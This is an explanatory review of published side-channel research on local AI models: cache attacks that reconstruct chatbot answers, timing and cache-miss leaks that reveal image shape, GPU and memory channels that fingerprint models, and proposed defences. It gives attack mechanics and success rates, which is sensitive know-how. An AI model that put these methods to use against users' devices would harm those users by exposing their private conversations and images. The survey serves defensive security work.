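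A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few for each token, so an attacker can also recover text by tracking which experts run. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, did this on an AMD Threadripper Pro workstation processor and recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers. They also identified the illness in a patient's prompt 99.8% of the time from a list of 116, but those prompts followed a template the attacker knew. With freely written prompts, accuracy fell to between 57% and 69%, even when the researchers recorded expert use directly instead of inferring it from the cache. The attacker must share a processor core and a model library with the victim, and the method doesn't apply to models without experts, such as Llama 3.

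### Monitoring the answer as it becomes text

Weiss and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on any model without access to its file. They targeted the detokenizer, which looks up the text for each new token in a table. This lookup happens on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU.

Each program keeps this table in its own private memory, so the attacker has to use Prime+Probe instead of Flush+Reload. Many other operations also affect the cache, so the attacker has to measure it at the right moment.

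Programs don't share the table, but they normally share one copy of the detokenizer code that reads it, so an attacker can use Flush+Reload to detect when that code starts running. The attacker then immediately uses Prime+Probe to see what the lookup does to the L1 cache. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, the researchers detected 97.7% of them with no false alarms.

### Why one reading isn't enough

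Memory on the tested machines comes in pages of 4,096 bytes, and the cache stores data in blocks of 64 bytes. Each page therefore has 64 blocks, one for each of the L1 cache's 64 sets. If the table starts at the beginning of a page and lists the tokens in order, the set for a token is

set = ((token number × entry size) mod 4,096) ÷ 64, rounded down

Suppose each entry takes 32 bytes. Tokens 0 and 1 belong to set 0, tokens 2 and 3 to set 1, and so on up to tokens 126 and 127 in set 63. Token 128 is at the start of the next page, so it belongs to set 0 again. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so about 500 tokens belong to each set, compared with about 2,000 for Llama 3.

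Even a perfect reading would leave the attacker with hundreds of possible tokens, and real readings are noisy. Data in the L1 cache arrives only a few processor cycles sooner than data outside it, so small disturbances can hide the difference. The attacker can't repeat the measurement, because the model has already moved on to the next token. When Weiss and colleagues trained a program to identify tokens from single readings, it was right less than 1% of the time.

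### How a language model fills in the rest

A sequence of readings is much more useful than a single one. Text messages on old mobile phones were similarly ambiguous, because each number key stood for several letters. Pressing 4663 could mean "good", "home" or "gone", but usually only one of those words made sense in the sentence.

Weiss and colleagues sorted the cache readings into 64 groups and gave each group a symbol. They then trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into English, 32 tokens at a time, with the previous passage as context. Translating the symbols is harder than reading the phone keys because each symbol stands for hundreds of tokens and about a quarter of the readings end up in the wrong group.

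A choice between 64 symbols carries at most 6 bits of information, while a choice between 32,000 tokens requires about 15. The language model has to fill in the rest using learned patterns of which words usually appear together. These patterns let it recover the meaning of an answer from such poor readings, but it can also produce a fluent sentence about the wrong subject.

The main tests used a laptop with an Intel Core i7-8650U and a desktop with a Core i7-11700K. The victim ran either llama.cpp or Hugging Face Transformers. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each reconstruction with the original and judged whether it revealed meaningful and accurate information. The table gives the range of success rates across the computers and software.

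| Type of answer | First 32 tokens, Phi-3-mini | First 32 tokens, Llama 3 | Full answer, Phi-3-mini | Full answer, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation (UltraChat) | 55–62% | 26–45% | 84–87% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice (ChatDoctor) | 64–85% | 34–52% | 90–93% | 60–81% |
| Computer code (Code-Alpaca) | 85–90% | 50–82% | 88–96% | 49–87% |

Llama 3 probably scored lower because its larger vocabulary means more tokens share each cache set. Medical advice and code were generally easier to reconstruct than general conversation because their wording is more predictable. Some of that wording is useless to an attacker. For example, one of the published medical answers begins with a stock greeting that contains no information about the patient.

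These success rates measure whether the attacker recovered the general meaning, sometimes by a very low standard. In one example, the attack turned an answer about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" sharing some common symptoms. GPT-4.1-mini counted this as a success, although the attacker would not have learned what illness the user had asked about. Fewer than 1% of the reconstructions of full conversational and medical answers matched the original exactly.

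### The test on a working assistant

For their main tests, Weiss and colleagues recorded the cache pattern of each token 50 times, then combined recordings to match existing texts instead of eavesdropping on live conversations. This makes it easier to compare models and computers, but it leaves out some of the timing problems of a real conversation.

The researchers also attacked a running copy of the AI agent OpenClaw, using Phi-3-mini and 25,000 conversational prompts. The attack succeeded on 30% of opening passages, compared with 62% in the equivalent test on assembled recordings. On a newer Intel laptop processor, the Core i9-13950HX, the success rate on assembled recordings was 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3. The researchers didn't test OpenClaw on that processor, where the success rate might have been lower still.

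An attack with a 30% success rate could still do serious harm, because an agent may run for weeks and handle hundreds of messages, and the attacker doesn't need to understand all of them. But the OpenClaw result is a better guide to the risk on a real PC than the figures above 80% in the table.

### What each attacker needs

The attack on the embedding table requires that the attacker can read the model file and that the software does the embedding lookup on the CPU. A desktop PC usually meets the first condition, because programs running under one user account can usually open the same files. The attacker can run on a different processor core from the victim.

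The attack on the detokenizer works without the model file, but the attacker must run on the same core as the victim at the same time, which is possible only with SMT. Many recent Intel processors combine fast cores that have SMT with slower cores that don't, so the attacker gets no readings while the victim is on a slower core. Intel has also left SMT out of some newer chips, including its Core Ultra 200S desktop processors.

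The attacker must also send the model prompts beforehand to build a record of its cache patterns. Weiss and colleagues could do this in about six minutes with 250 prompts that asked the model to repeat lists of words. These prompts would look odd in a log. Getting similar results from ordinary questions took about 7,650 prompts and three hours, during which a laptop's owner might notice the model was busy.

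Training the language models takes longer: on a professional GPU, it took up to six hours for the opening passages and four days for the rest of the answer. The attacker has to collect the training data and the private conversation before the chatbot restarts, but can train the models later on another computer. The attack recovers only answers, because the detokenizer doesn't process the prompt, but an answer often reveals what the user asked.

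### Protecting the embedding table

The simplest fix is to stop sharing the model file by having the chatbot copy the model into private memory instead of mapping the file. Flush+Reload then no longer works on the table. Gao and colleagues found that this made loading 17% slower in llama.cpp. It also used about 32% more memory when two or more copies of the program were running, but a laptop owner with one chatbot would avoid most of that extra memory use. The operating system must not merge identical memory pages afterwards, since that would share the memory again.

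Gao and colleagues prefer to let only approved programs map the model file, which would keep the benefits of sharing. They say that local chatbot software doesn't yet offer this. Ordinary file permissions can partly enforce this restriction if the chatbot has its own user account and other accounts can't read its files.

Software could also hide which row it needs. Adiletta and Sunar suggest reading random rows as a distraction, or accessing the table in the same way for every token. The second option could be slow. Llama 3.1 8B's table has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers and takes up about 1 GB at two bytes per number. The memory in Gao and colleagues' main test PC can deliver at most about 51 GB a second, so reading the whole table would add about 20 milliseconds to every token. Phi-3.5-mini generated a token in only about 10 milliseconds on that PC.

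Moving the lookup to a separate GPU takes it out of the CPU's cache, as the Transformers result showed. The table then uses GPU memory, and Gao and colleagues warn that attackers might be able to adapt existing GPU cache attacks. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) mention replacing the table with deep hash embeddings in *SparSEEty*, although their attack recovers text from other parts of a model.

### Protecting the detokenizer

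Turning off SMT blocks the detokenizer attack. The performance loss of 25% to 35% mentioned earlier comes from a 2019 TechSpot article about Intel processors, so it doesn't measure the effect on a local chatbot. A chatbot that does most of its work on a GPU would probably slow down less, but other programs on the computer would slow down too. Core scheduling, a more selective option in Linux, lets programs use the same core at the same time only if they belong to the same trusted group.

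Developers could have the software reorder the detokenizer's table while it runs. The attacker's record would then be out of date, but Weiss and colleagues point out that the attacker could make a new one. Collecting the data takes only six minutes with the faster method, so the software would have to reorder the table often.

Another possibility is to stop sharing the detokenizer's code. The attacker uses that code to time the readings, which would be much noisier without it. Each program would need a private copy in memory, since an attacker can map a library file as easily as a model file. The code is tiny compared with a model's weights, so the extra memory should not be a problem. But this wouldn't remove the leak from the table, and an attacker might find another way to time the readings.

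Dividing the cache between programs could also help against both attacks. But Intel's hardware feature for dividing the last-level cache is available mainly on server processors, and it would not separate two threads that share an L1 cache.

### Phones and other Arm devices

The detokenizer attack is unlikely to work on most phones in its current form. Most phone processors use Arm cores without SMT, and Apple's processors don't have it either. Two apps may take turns on a core, but the attacker needs to be running at the moment the victim converts a token. Weiss and colleagues considered instead using the last-level cache, which cores share, but found it had too many sets to check in the time available.

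The lack of SMT doesn't prevent the attack on the embedding table, because Flush+Reload can work between cores. Researchers have already used Flush+Reload on edge devices to recover a model's architecture, according to the survey described earlier. On a phone, private storage is the stronger protection, and apps normally keep their files there. If the attacker's app can't open the chatbot's model file, it can't map the file into its own memory.

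An Arm module running Linux in a factory or a vehicle may not have that protection. If programs from several suppliers can read the same model file, and llama.cpp does the lookup on the CPU, the conditions are similar to those on the tested PCs. The attacker would still need a way to clear data from the cache, and the operating system may not let ordinary programs use the processor's instructions for this. Neither team tested such a module, so its owner can't assume that the attack would fail, or that it would work as well as it did on Intel processors.

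## Deducing what image a local model is looking at

Many local chatbots accept pictures as well as text. In March 2026, Hadad and Guri showed that the time such a model takes to process an image reveals the image's shape. They also found that cache misses, which are memory requests for data that isn't in the cache, can help distinguish visually dense images such as X-rays from sparse ones such as documents. Neither signal reproduces the picture, so the attacker learns much less than from attacks that recover a chatbot's text.

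### Why some images take more work

A vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts those into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023, resized every image to a single square of 336 by 336 pixels. Every image therefore took about the same computation, but large images lost fine detail.

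Its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, cuts a large image into several squares, called patches. It chooses a grid of m by n patches to suit the image's shape, then adds a shrunken copy of the whole image so that the model still sees the overall scene:

patches = (m × n) + 1

An image twice as tall as it is wide uses a 1 × 2 grid, which gives 3 patches. A square image uses a 2 × 2 grid, which gives 5. LLaVA (2024), the project that produced the model, lists seven possible grids.

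| Image shape | Grid | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long as it is wide | 1 × 2 or 2 × 1 | 3 |
| Three times as long | 1 × 3 or 3 × 1 | 4 |
| Square | 2 × 2 | 5 |
| Four times as long | 1 × 4 or 4 × 1 | 5 |

Even an attacker who knows the exact number of patches can't tell an upright image from a sideways one, or a square from a very long strip.

### What the run time reveals

Hadad and Guri wrote scripts to generate 250 images per category. They ran LLaVA-NeXT in llama.cpp, mainly on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-13700, and repeated the main comparisons on an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X. On the Intel PC, square images took about 110 seconds and rectangular ones about 48 seconds. The times for the two groups never overlapped, whether or not they had cleared the system's caches first, so time alone always identified the group.

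The square images had five patches rather than three, or 1.67 times as many, but took about 2.3 times as long. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from attention, where the model compares each piece of its input with the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, so attention alone could take up to 2.8 times as long. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the AMD processor took 18 seconds for three patches and 29 for five, a ratio of only 1.61. Something about the Intel PC must also have slowed down the larger images.

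These times come from llama.cpp's log, which records how long the model works on the image and question before it starts to answer. An attacker would see the processor become busy and later go quiet, a period that also includes writing the answer. Hadad and Guri report that the logged phase took more than 95% of the total, so the gap between portrait and square images would still be easy to see if answers were short. But if the model spent a minute writing about a portrait image, the processor would be busy for about as long as with a square one.

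The length of the runs suggests that the model used only the CPU, and the paper gives no timings for a GPU. A GPU would process the image much faster, so the gap would be shorter and the answer would probably take up more of the total time. A small Linux module without a GPU is closer to the tested set-up. On any device, the attacker also has to work out which busy period belongs to the chatbot, because the processor's totals include the activity of every other program.

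### Shape in one model, size in another

LLaVA 1.5 took nearly the same time for every shape, as expected from its fixed input size. Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, took about 60% longer for square images. Hadad and Guri conclude that the leak comes from how newer models prepare images rather than from one program's code.

That conclusion is sound, but Qwen2-VL leaks something slightly different. According to its developers' paper, *Qwen2-VL* (2024), the number of image tokens depends mainly on the image's original resolution. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for a later model in the series, Qwen3-VL:

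tokens = (height × width) ÷ (16 × 16 × 4)

An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, and a tall image with the same number of pixels becomes about as many. The run time therefore reveals the image's size rather than its shape, and the square test images presumably had more pixels than the portrait ones. Size could sometimes be more useful to an attacker than shape, since screenshots from one phone model usually have the same number of pixels. The leak also affects newer models, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) shows that the series has kept variable token counts from Qwen2-VL through Qwen3-VL.

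### What cache misses add

Timing can't distinguish two images of the same shape and size. For those, Hadad and Guri used the processor's performance counters to count last-level cache misses. They ran LLaVA-NeXT on the Intel PC with four types of image, all 672 by 672 pixels.

| Image type | Mean run time | Mean cache misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 107.4 seconds | 16.9 billion |
| Document | 107.6 seconds | 17.6 billion |
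| Natural scene | 109.0 seconds | 17.8 billion |
| X-ray | 110.5 seconds | 17.9 billion |

X-rays caused about 6% more misses than noise, but less than 2% more than documents. The gap between noise and X-rays stayed at a billion misses when the researchers kept two other cores busy. They don't report the same test for documents and X-rays, a comparison that is harder and matters more in a clinic.

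The AMD processor showed no difference, with 4.6 billion misses for both noise and X-rays. Hadad and Guri attribute this to its larger last-level cache (64 MB, compared with 30 MB on the other processor) and predict that edge devices with small caches will leak more. Two processors are too few to establish that cache size is the cause, because these two also differ in many other ways.

The cause of the signal on the Intel PC is also uncertain. The researchers believe that dense images make the attention step process more features and so use more memory. However, *Privado* (2018) found that most of a neural network's computation reads the same memory locations whatever the input. It examined older kinds of network, but attention also consists largely of matrix multiplications with a fixed pattern of access.

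Longer answers are another possible cause, because the model reads its weights again for every token it writes. The smallest LLaVA-NeXT has about 7 billion weights, or roughly 3.5 GB at half a byte each. Reading them in 64-byte blocks could cause about 55 million misses per token, so 18 extra tokens would account for the whole gap between noise and X-rays. The paper doesn't give answer lengths. One problem with this explanation is that longer answers should have caused extra misses on the AMD processor too.

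### Combining the two signals

For the final test, Hadad and Guri gave each type of image a fixed shape. They trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about run time and cache misses, on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Image type | Shape | Images identified correctly | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical report | Portrait | 73% | 92% |
| Chest X-ray | Portrait | 93% | 78% |
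| Encrypted data | Square | 100% | 79% |
| Technical schematic | Square | 67% | 100% |

Overall accuracy was 84%. The tree never confused a portrait image with a square one, so every mistake was between two types of the same shape. An attacker with only the run time would have had to guess between those two and been right about half the time, so the cache misses improved accuracy considerably on this PC.

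The tree's 93% accuracy on X-rays would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because the tree also labelled 27% of the medical reports as X-rays. If only one in ten portrait images at a clinic were an X-ray, about 28% of the images labelled "X-ray" would be X-rays.

The test used synthetic images rather than real medical images or documents. The same script function drew the "chest X-rays" and the "technical schematics", so the test measured whether the attacker could separate dense patterns from sparse or random ones. The synthetic medical reports were twice as tall as they were wide, while an A4 page is only about 1.4 times as tall as it is wide, which falls between the two shapes tested. A clinic therefore can't determine from these results whether its scanned pages would look like portrait or square images to an attacker.

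### Other work that depends on the input

Image grids are one case of a wider problem. When a program does less work for some inputs, its running time reveals something about the input. Some AI chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero. *FeatureBleed* (2026) describes how this lets an attacker deduce private attributes from the time a model takes, because the number of zeros varies between records.

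Text models can have the same weakness. In speculative decoding, the software drafts several tokens with little computation, and the main model checks them together. How many it accepts depends on the text. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an attack that used this to identify users' queries with over 90% accuracy, although that attacker monitored network packets instead of sharing the device.

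The problem extends to microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) discusses earlier work in which run time revealed which activation function a network used. Activation functions are the simple functions a network applies between its larger calculations. The paper proposes writing them so that they always take the same time to run.

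### Making every image take the same time

Hadad and Guri propose a similar defence for images, called constant-work padding. The software would process every image as a 2 × 2 grid, so that a portrait image also took five patches. They calculated the slowdown from their timings and did not build or test the defence. On the Intel PC, a portrait image would take 111 seconds instead of 49, about 126% longer. Square images would take no longer than before, so someone who used equal numbers of each would wait about 39% longer in total. The AMD timings imply an increase of about 61% for portrait images.

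Padding would take far more computation in a model that allows very large images. One test of Qwen2-VL allowed up to 16,384 tokens per image. An image of 896 by 896 pixels needs 1,024 tokens in that model, so padding it to the maximum would mean processing 16 times as many. Padding would be practical only with a much lower limit.

Finishing early and delaying the answer would take less computation. *FeatureBleed* proposes this for online services, where the server waits until the longest possible processing time has passed before it replies. This hides the processing time from a remote user, but not from a program on the same device, which can detect the processor going idle after 49 seconds. The padding therefore has to be real work when the attacker is co-resident.

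The other proposal is a "privacy mode" that shrinks every image to one patch, as LLaVA 1.5 did. This would be fast, but the model would see less detail. The loss varies between models. *Flash-VL 2B* (2025) compared fixed and variable resolution with two vision encoders. Variable resolution raised the score on a test of reading text in images from 184 to 383 with one encoder, but lowered it from 386 to 367 with the other. A clinic that wants to hide its scanned documents could therefore choose a model that still reads them well at a fixed resolution.

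A compromise is to keep each image's proportions but resize it to a fixed number of tokens. *Qwen2-VL* tried this for other reasons and found only small changes in performance, although no single number of tokens was best for every task. *MMTok* (2025) found that a fixed count of about 2,048 tokens gave worse results in a Qwen model than the variable setting, which used far fewer. Neither paper measured whether a fixed count hides the image from an attacker. A fixed count should remove most of the difference in run time between images, but not necessarily the difference in cache misses.

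### Restricting the performance counters

Hadad and Guri recommend defending against the cache signal by blocking ordinary programs from the performance counters. Linux controls this access with a setting called perf_event_paranoid, where higher numbers are stricter. The researchers set it to −1, the least strict level, while collecting their data, but they say the attack also works at level 2, the standard kernel's default according to Sysctl Explorer's *perf_event_paranoid*.

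Level 2 would still restrict the attacker considerably. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security*, an ordinary program at this level can monitor individual processes but not the whole system, and the kernel checks its permissions by user account. The assumption that attacker and victim share an account therefore matters, because a program under another account would normally fail that check. Such a program could still measure how long the processor stayed busy.

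The paper also states that Ubuntu and Debian leave the counters open by default, but other sources contradict this. According to Ubuntu's security notice *CVE 2023 2235*, its kernels block unprivileged users from the counters unless someone changes the setting. Cook, in *Provide kernel.perf_event_paranoid sysctl level 3*, requested the stricter level for Ubuntu because Debian and Android already had such a restriction. The Ubuntu PCs in the experiment would therefore have blocked the cache attack by default. Hadad and Guri reply that people who run local models often open the counters to tune performance, which is more likely on a developer's workstation than in a clinic.

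Edge devices don't always get the same defaults as PCs. Cascardo, in *perf_event_open is not restricted to admin by default*, reported that an Ubuntu kernel for the Raspberry Pi, a small computer common in embedded projects, lacked the restriction until an update added it. The recommended level 3 may also have no effect on some boards, because Ubuntu added that level with its own patch and the standard kernel documentation describes nothing stricter than level 2. Whoever maintains such a board should check that an ordinary program can't read the counters.

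If developers need the counters, Hadad and Guri suggest that the operating system could add random memory activity while the model runs. This would slow the device and drain its battery. They didn't test how much activity would hide the signal.

Phone GPUs have their own counters. Yang, Chen and colleagues used an app without special privileges to read those on Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs and recover usernames and passwords typed on Android phones. No one has shown the same attack on a vision-language model, but a model running on the GPU would affect such counters too. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes a new restriction for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are in about 45% of Android devices. Only developer tools and apps marked for debugging can now use the GPU's profiling functions. According to the Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering*, other phone makers can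 use the same mechanism from Android 16 QPR2, but each has to apply it to its own GPU driver.

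## Identifying a model from delays on a shared GPU and shared memory

Delays on shared hardware can reveal which model a program is running as well as what its user is doing. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) showed this on three desktop GPUs. The attacker timed how long another program kept the GPU and used the pattern to pick the right model from a list of 20, with an average score of 94.40%. The victim programs were training the models rather than answering requests with them, so the result doesn't directly apply to a phone or camera that runs a finished model. Other researchers have identified finished models on edge hardware using different signals. These attacks reveal a model's architecture (the number, type and order of its layers) or just its family, but not its weights.

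### How time slicing gives the pattern away

In time slicing, a scheduler in an NVIDIA GPU cycles through the programs with waiting jobs and gives each a turn with the whole GPU.

NVIDIA hasn't fully disclosed how long a turn can last, so Kim and colleagues measured it. They timed test jobs of increasing length, each alone and then beside another program. Jobs shorter than about 2 milliseconds took the same time in both cases. Above that length, jobs suddenly took longer beside the other program, because the GPU interrupted them to give the other program a turn. All three GPUs had the same limit.

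A program with less than 2 milliseconds of work finishes its turn early, so the length of the turn shows how much work it had. To measure this, the attacker submits a job that is too long for one turn but does nothing except count its way through an empty loop. The GPU starts the job, interrupts it for the victim's turn, and then lets it finish:

measured time = attacker's own running time + victim's turn + a small overhead

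The attacker knows how long its job takes alone, so it can work out the length of the victim's turn. Repeating the measurement thousands of times produces a record of the victim's turns in order.

The attack needs no special privileges. It uses ordinary timing functions in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on its GPUs. Earlier attacks either read the GPU's performance counters, which NVIDIA has since restricted to administrators, or competed with the victim for a cache. This attack barely uses the GPU's caches or memory, so dividing them between programs wouldn't stop it.

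### Recognising a model in training

Training a neural network repeats the same series of GPU jobs for each batch of images, and the series depends on the architecture. VGG-13, an image-recognition model, has two more layers than VGG-11, so its pattern of GPU turns takes longer to repeat.

Kim and colleagues tested 20 image-recognition models: eight versions of VGG, eight of ResNet and its relatives, and four of ShuffleNet. The attacker trained every model and recorded its pattern, then trained a small neural network to match recordings to models. In the test, the victim trained one of the models on 4,000 images, either the same ones the attacker had used or different ones.

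| GPU | Generation | Score, same images | Score, different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing (2018) | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere (2020) | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace (2022) | 95.75% | 94.43% |

The score, called F1, combines how often the attacker's answers were right with the share of each model's runs it identified. Random guessing would score about 5%. The attacker did almost as well with unfamiliar images, so it doesn't need to know the victim's training data.

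The paper calls the attack "model recovery", but the attacker can only choose among models it has already recorded, and would give any other model the wrong name. The amount of preparation needed is also unclear. The paper gives both 100 recordings per model and 20,000 in total, but 100 recordings for each of 20 models would total only 2,000.

### Busy GPUs and finished models

Other programs on the GPU make the pattern harder to recognize. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three copies of a test program in the background. The average score was 85.87% when the attacker had recorded with the same number of copies as ran beside the victim. Across all combinations, including mismatched ones, it was 73.74%. The worst score was 50.16%, when the attacker had recorded with one copy and the victim ran beside three.

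An attacker could use a standard NVIDIA tool to check how busy the GPU is, then choose recordings to match. But this test always used the same background program. A browser, a video call and a game would disturb the pattern less predictably, so the score on an ordinary PC could be even lower.

Running a finished model would give this attacker less data than training one. A desktop GPU can classify a single photo in a few milliseconds, which might take only a handful of turns on the GPU. A chatbot could be an easier target because it repeats similar work for every token, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one. They did identify which of 200 websites a user had opened in Chrome, with 92.84% accuracy. Drawing a web page uses the GPU lightly and irregularly, so the method isn't limited to long training runs.

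The tested hardware resembles a gaming PC or a small on-site server more than an embedded module or a phone. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work on AMD and Intel GPUs, which also use time slicing, but they tested only NVIDIA cards. NVIDIA's software for car computers lets the manufacturer vary the limit on a turn by program priority, so an attacker there would have to measure the limit again.

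### Hiding the pattern of turns

Kim and colleagues proposed several defences but tested none as a complete protection. NVIDIA could restrict CUDA's timing functions or make them less precise, although an attacker might find another clock. Security software could look for the attack, but the attacker's job uses so little of the GPU that the usual warning signs, such as a surge in cache misses, don't appear. The driver could also vary the limit on a turn unpredictably, which would disrupt the attacker's calculations.

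Fixed-length turns on the GPU would hide how much work the victim had. NVIDIA's add-on for Kubernetes, a system that manages software on servers, can give programs equal turns. But to hide the workload, the GPU would have to stay idle for the rest of a turn whenever a program finished early, which wastes computing time.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several CUDA programs run on the GPU at once instead of taking turns. In the researchers' measurements, it removed the signal between two such programs. Graphics programs can't use it, however, so the attacker could still identify websites. CUDA programs that run at the same time also compete for the GPU's caches and memory, and other side-channel attacks exploit this competition.

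NVIDIA told the researchers that the threat would be difficult to eliminate without significantly reducing performance. It advised people with very sensitive work to use the hardware partitions (MIG) or confidential computing features of its recent server GPUs. The three cards in the experiment have neither, so a PC owner's main protection is to avoid running untrusted programs. A web page probably couldn't carry out the attack, because browsers tend to remove empty loops and don't offer a suitable timer.

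### Fingerprinting models on embedded modules

The evidence for embedded devices is more direct, although it comes from memory use rather than delays. In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (2022), Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues identified finished image-recognition models on three of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which manufacturers build into products such as robots and cameras. The attacker ran tegrastats, a monitoring tool that comes with the modules and works without administrator rights. It reports the whole system's memory use and how busy the CPU and GPU are.

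A Jetson has unified memory, so its total memory use includes everything the model keeps on the GPU. Memory use rises and falls as a program loads a model and processes an image, in a pattern that depends on the model's architecture. The attacker buys the same type of module, records the patterns of well-known models, and trains a classifier to recognise them.

The researchers tested eight model families, including VGG, ResNet and MobileNet. They also tested versions the classifier had never seen. For example, they trained it on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, then tested it on ResNet-34. The table gives the share of models that the classifier assigned to the right family using all three types of data.

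| Module | Versions in the training data | Unseen versions |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 99% | 87.2% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 98.5% | 79.8% |
| Jetson TX2 | 98.9% | 95.6% |

Memory use mattered most. On the Nano, memory use alone was enough to identify the family about 98% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GPU use and 89.2% for CPU use.

These figures assume that only the model and the attacker's program are running. When Patwari and colleagues also ran an encryption program on the Nano, accuracy for familiar versions fell to 86.4% with 10 MB of data, 42.6% with 50 MB and 16.9% with 100 MB. Random guessing among the eight families would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers argue that such a small device is unlikely to run another memory-hungry program, because it would slow the model down. That is reasonable for a camera with one job. But co-residency is a greater worry on a module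 that runs software from several suppliers, and such a module would often have other programs using memory.

The attack may also depend on observing the model as it loads. Each recording came from a program that loaded a model, classified an image and stopped. A camera might load its model once and then run for months, with much steadier memory use, so the attacker might have to wait for a restart.

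Patwari and colleagues suggest restricting tegrastats to administrators, stopping programs that use it suspiciously, or adding noise to its figures. They didn't test these measures. Restricting the tool would be easy, but ordinary Linux programs can read the same totals in other ways, which would also have to be restricted.

The best evidence on phone-type hardware is the Arm Mali-G52 study mentioned earlier. According to the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the researchers used models compiled with TVM, a tool that converts a trained model into code for a particular chip and can record how long each operation takes. The researchers grouped these times into ranges to work out the architecture. The attack worked best when TVM's optimisation settings stayed the same. Disguising the operations' names made little difference, so a developer can't rely on that to hide a model. The review doesn't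 explain how an ordinary app would get another app's timing record, so the risk on a real phone is hard to judge.

### Signals through memory shared by a CPU and GPU

An attacker who can't use the GPU or a monitoring tool may still detect memory traffic. In *MC³*, Dagli, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a covert channel on three newer Jetson modules, the Orin AGX, Orin NX and Orin Nano. The CPU and GPU in these chips share main memory but no last-level cache, so attacks that rely on a shared last-level cache don't apply.

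The sending program runs on the CPU. It copies data through main memory to send a 1 and sleeps to send a 0. The receiving program runs on the GPU and continually times its own copying, which slows down whenever the sender is copying. Neither program has special privileges. A receiver on the CPU also works, but on the Orin AGX the GPU receiver was three to five times as fast.

The channel's top speed on the Orin AGX was 6.4 kilobits per second. The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 1% at that speed, but the results show 94.9% accuracy, or about one wrong bit in 20. Accuracy rose to 99.1% at 3.5 kilobits per second and 99.99% at 1.3. Even at the slowest speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.2 seconds to send.

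This supports Hadad and Guri's argument about unified memory, because contention crossed between the CPU and GPU of a real edge module. But the sender switched between heavy copying and sleep to make its signal as clear as possible, and a model's memory traffic changes less sharply. Dagli and colleagues also didn't try to identify a model or recover anything from one.

They didn't test a defence either. They note that memory controllers designed for security can reduce but not eliminate attacks that deliberately slow down memory. Dividing memory bandwidth between programs would weaken the signal, but this also has limits on current hardware.

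### Two GPUs that share main memory

Giving each program its own GPU prevents attacks based on time slicing, but the GPUs may still share the computer's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026) that a program on one GPU can detect a language model running on another. They used two servers and a smaller workstation with two professional NVIDIA cards. Among edge devices, the closest equivalent is an on-site server with several GPUs.

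A GPU reaches main memory through a component called the IOMMU, which checks the addresses the GPU uses and translates them with tables stored in main memory. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages, the IOMMU probably has to read more of these tables, which slows the attacker's own reads from main memory. Turning off the IOMMU on the workstation removed the signal, and turning it back on restored the signal. The amount of memory the victim touched mattered more than how fast it wrote. At a fixed 4 GB per second, writing over a large area produced a clear signal, but reusing a small area did not.

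The leak reveals how long the model spends on an answer rather than the model's architecture. When the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended, it ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. It could not find those boundaries in three of nine runs with the larger models. The researchers had set the length of each answer in these tests. When the length was left to the model, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

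For some models, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter. Accuracy was 95.5% for a very small Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. The method didn't work on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length. Used as a covert channel, the same path carried 20 bits per second, far slower than MC³.

The victim has to write to main memory steadily, which happens when a model is too large for its GPU and the software keeps part of it in main memory. Owners of small GPUs often run models this way. But one model with 7 billion weights ran so slowly this way that the attacker couldn't detect it. A standard server set-up using vLLM and LMCache, two popular programs for serving language models, also didn't leak in any of four tests. The attack on answer length also needs main memory to be busy already, although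 the attacker can create that load.

Song and colleagues tested two defences, one of which was to place the programs' data under different memory controllers. This cut the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3, but it requires a suitable server, because a computer with one processor generally spreads every program's data across the same controllers.

The other defence makes the victim use a constant amount of memory, about 256 MB. An attacker who had adapted to this could no longer tell small transfers from large ones. But the attack on answer length depends on how long the activity lasts, so the extra activity would presumably have to continue between answers. The researchers haven't fully measured how this would affect speed and energy use.

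### What the architecture is worth

Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker make it fail. An adversarial image contains small changes that a person wouldn't notice but that cause a model to misclassify it. An attacker who can't examine the victim's model can create such images using a similar model, and they may also work on the victim's.

Patwari and colleagues tried this attack on DenseNet-121, which classified about 83% of unaltered images correctly. Images altered using models from other families, or a mixture of models, reduced its accuracy to between 51% and 64%. Images altered using three DenseNet models reduced it to 28%. A third of those images were made with DenseNet-121 itself, so an attacker who knew only the family might reduce accuracy somewhat less.

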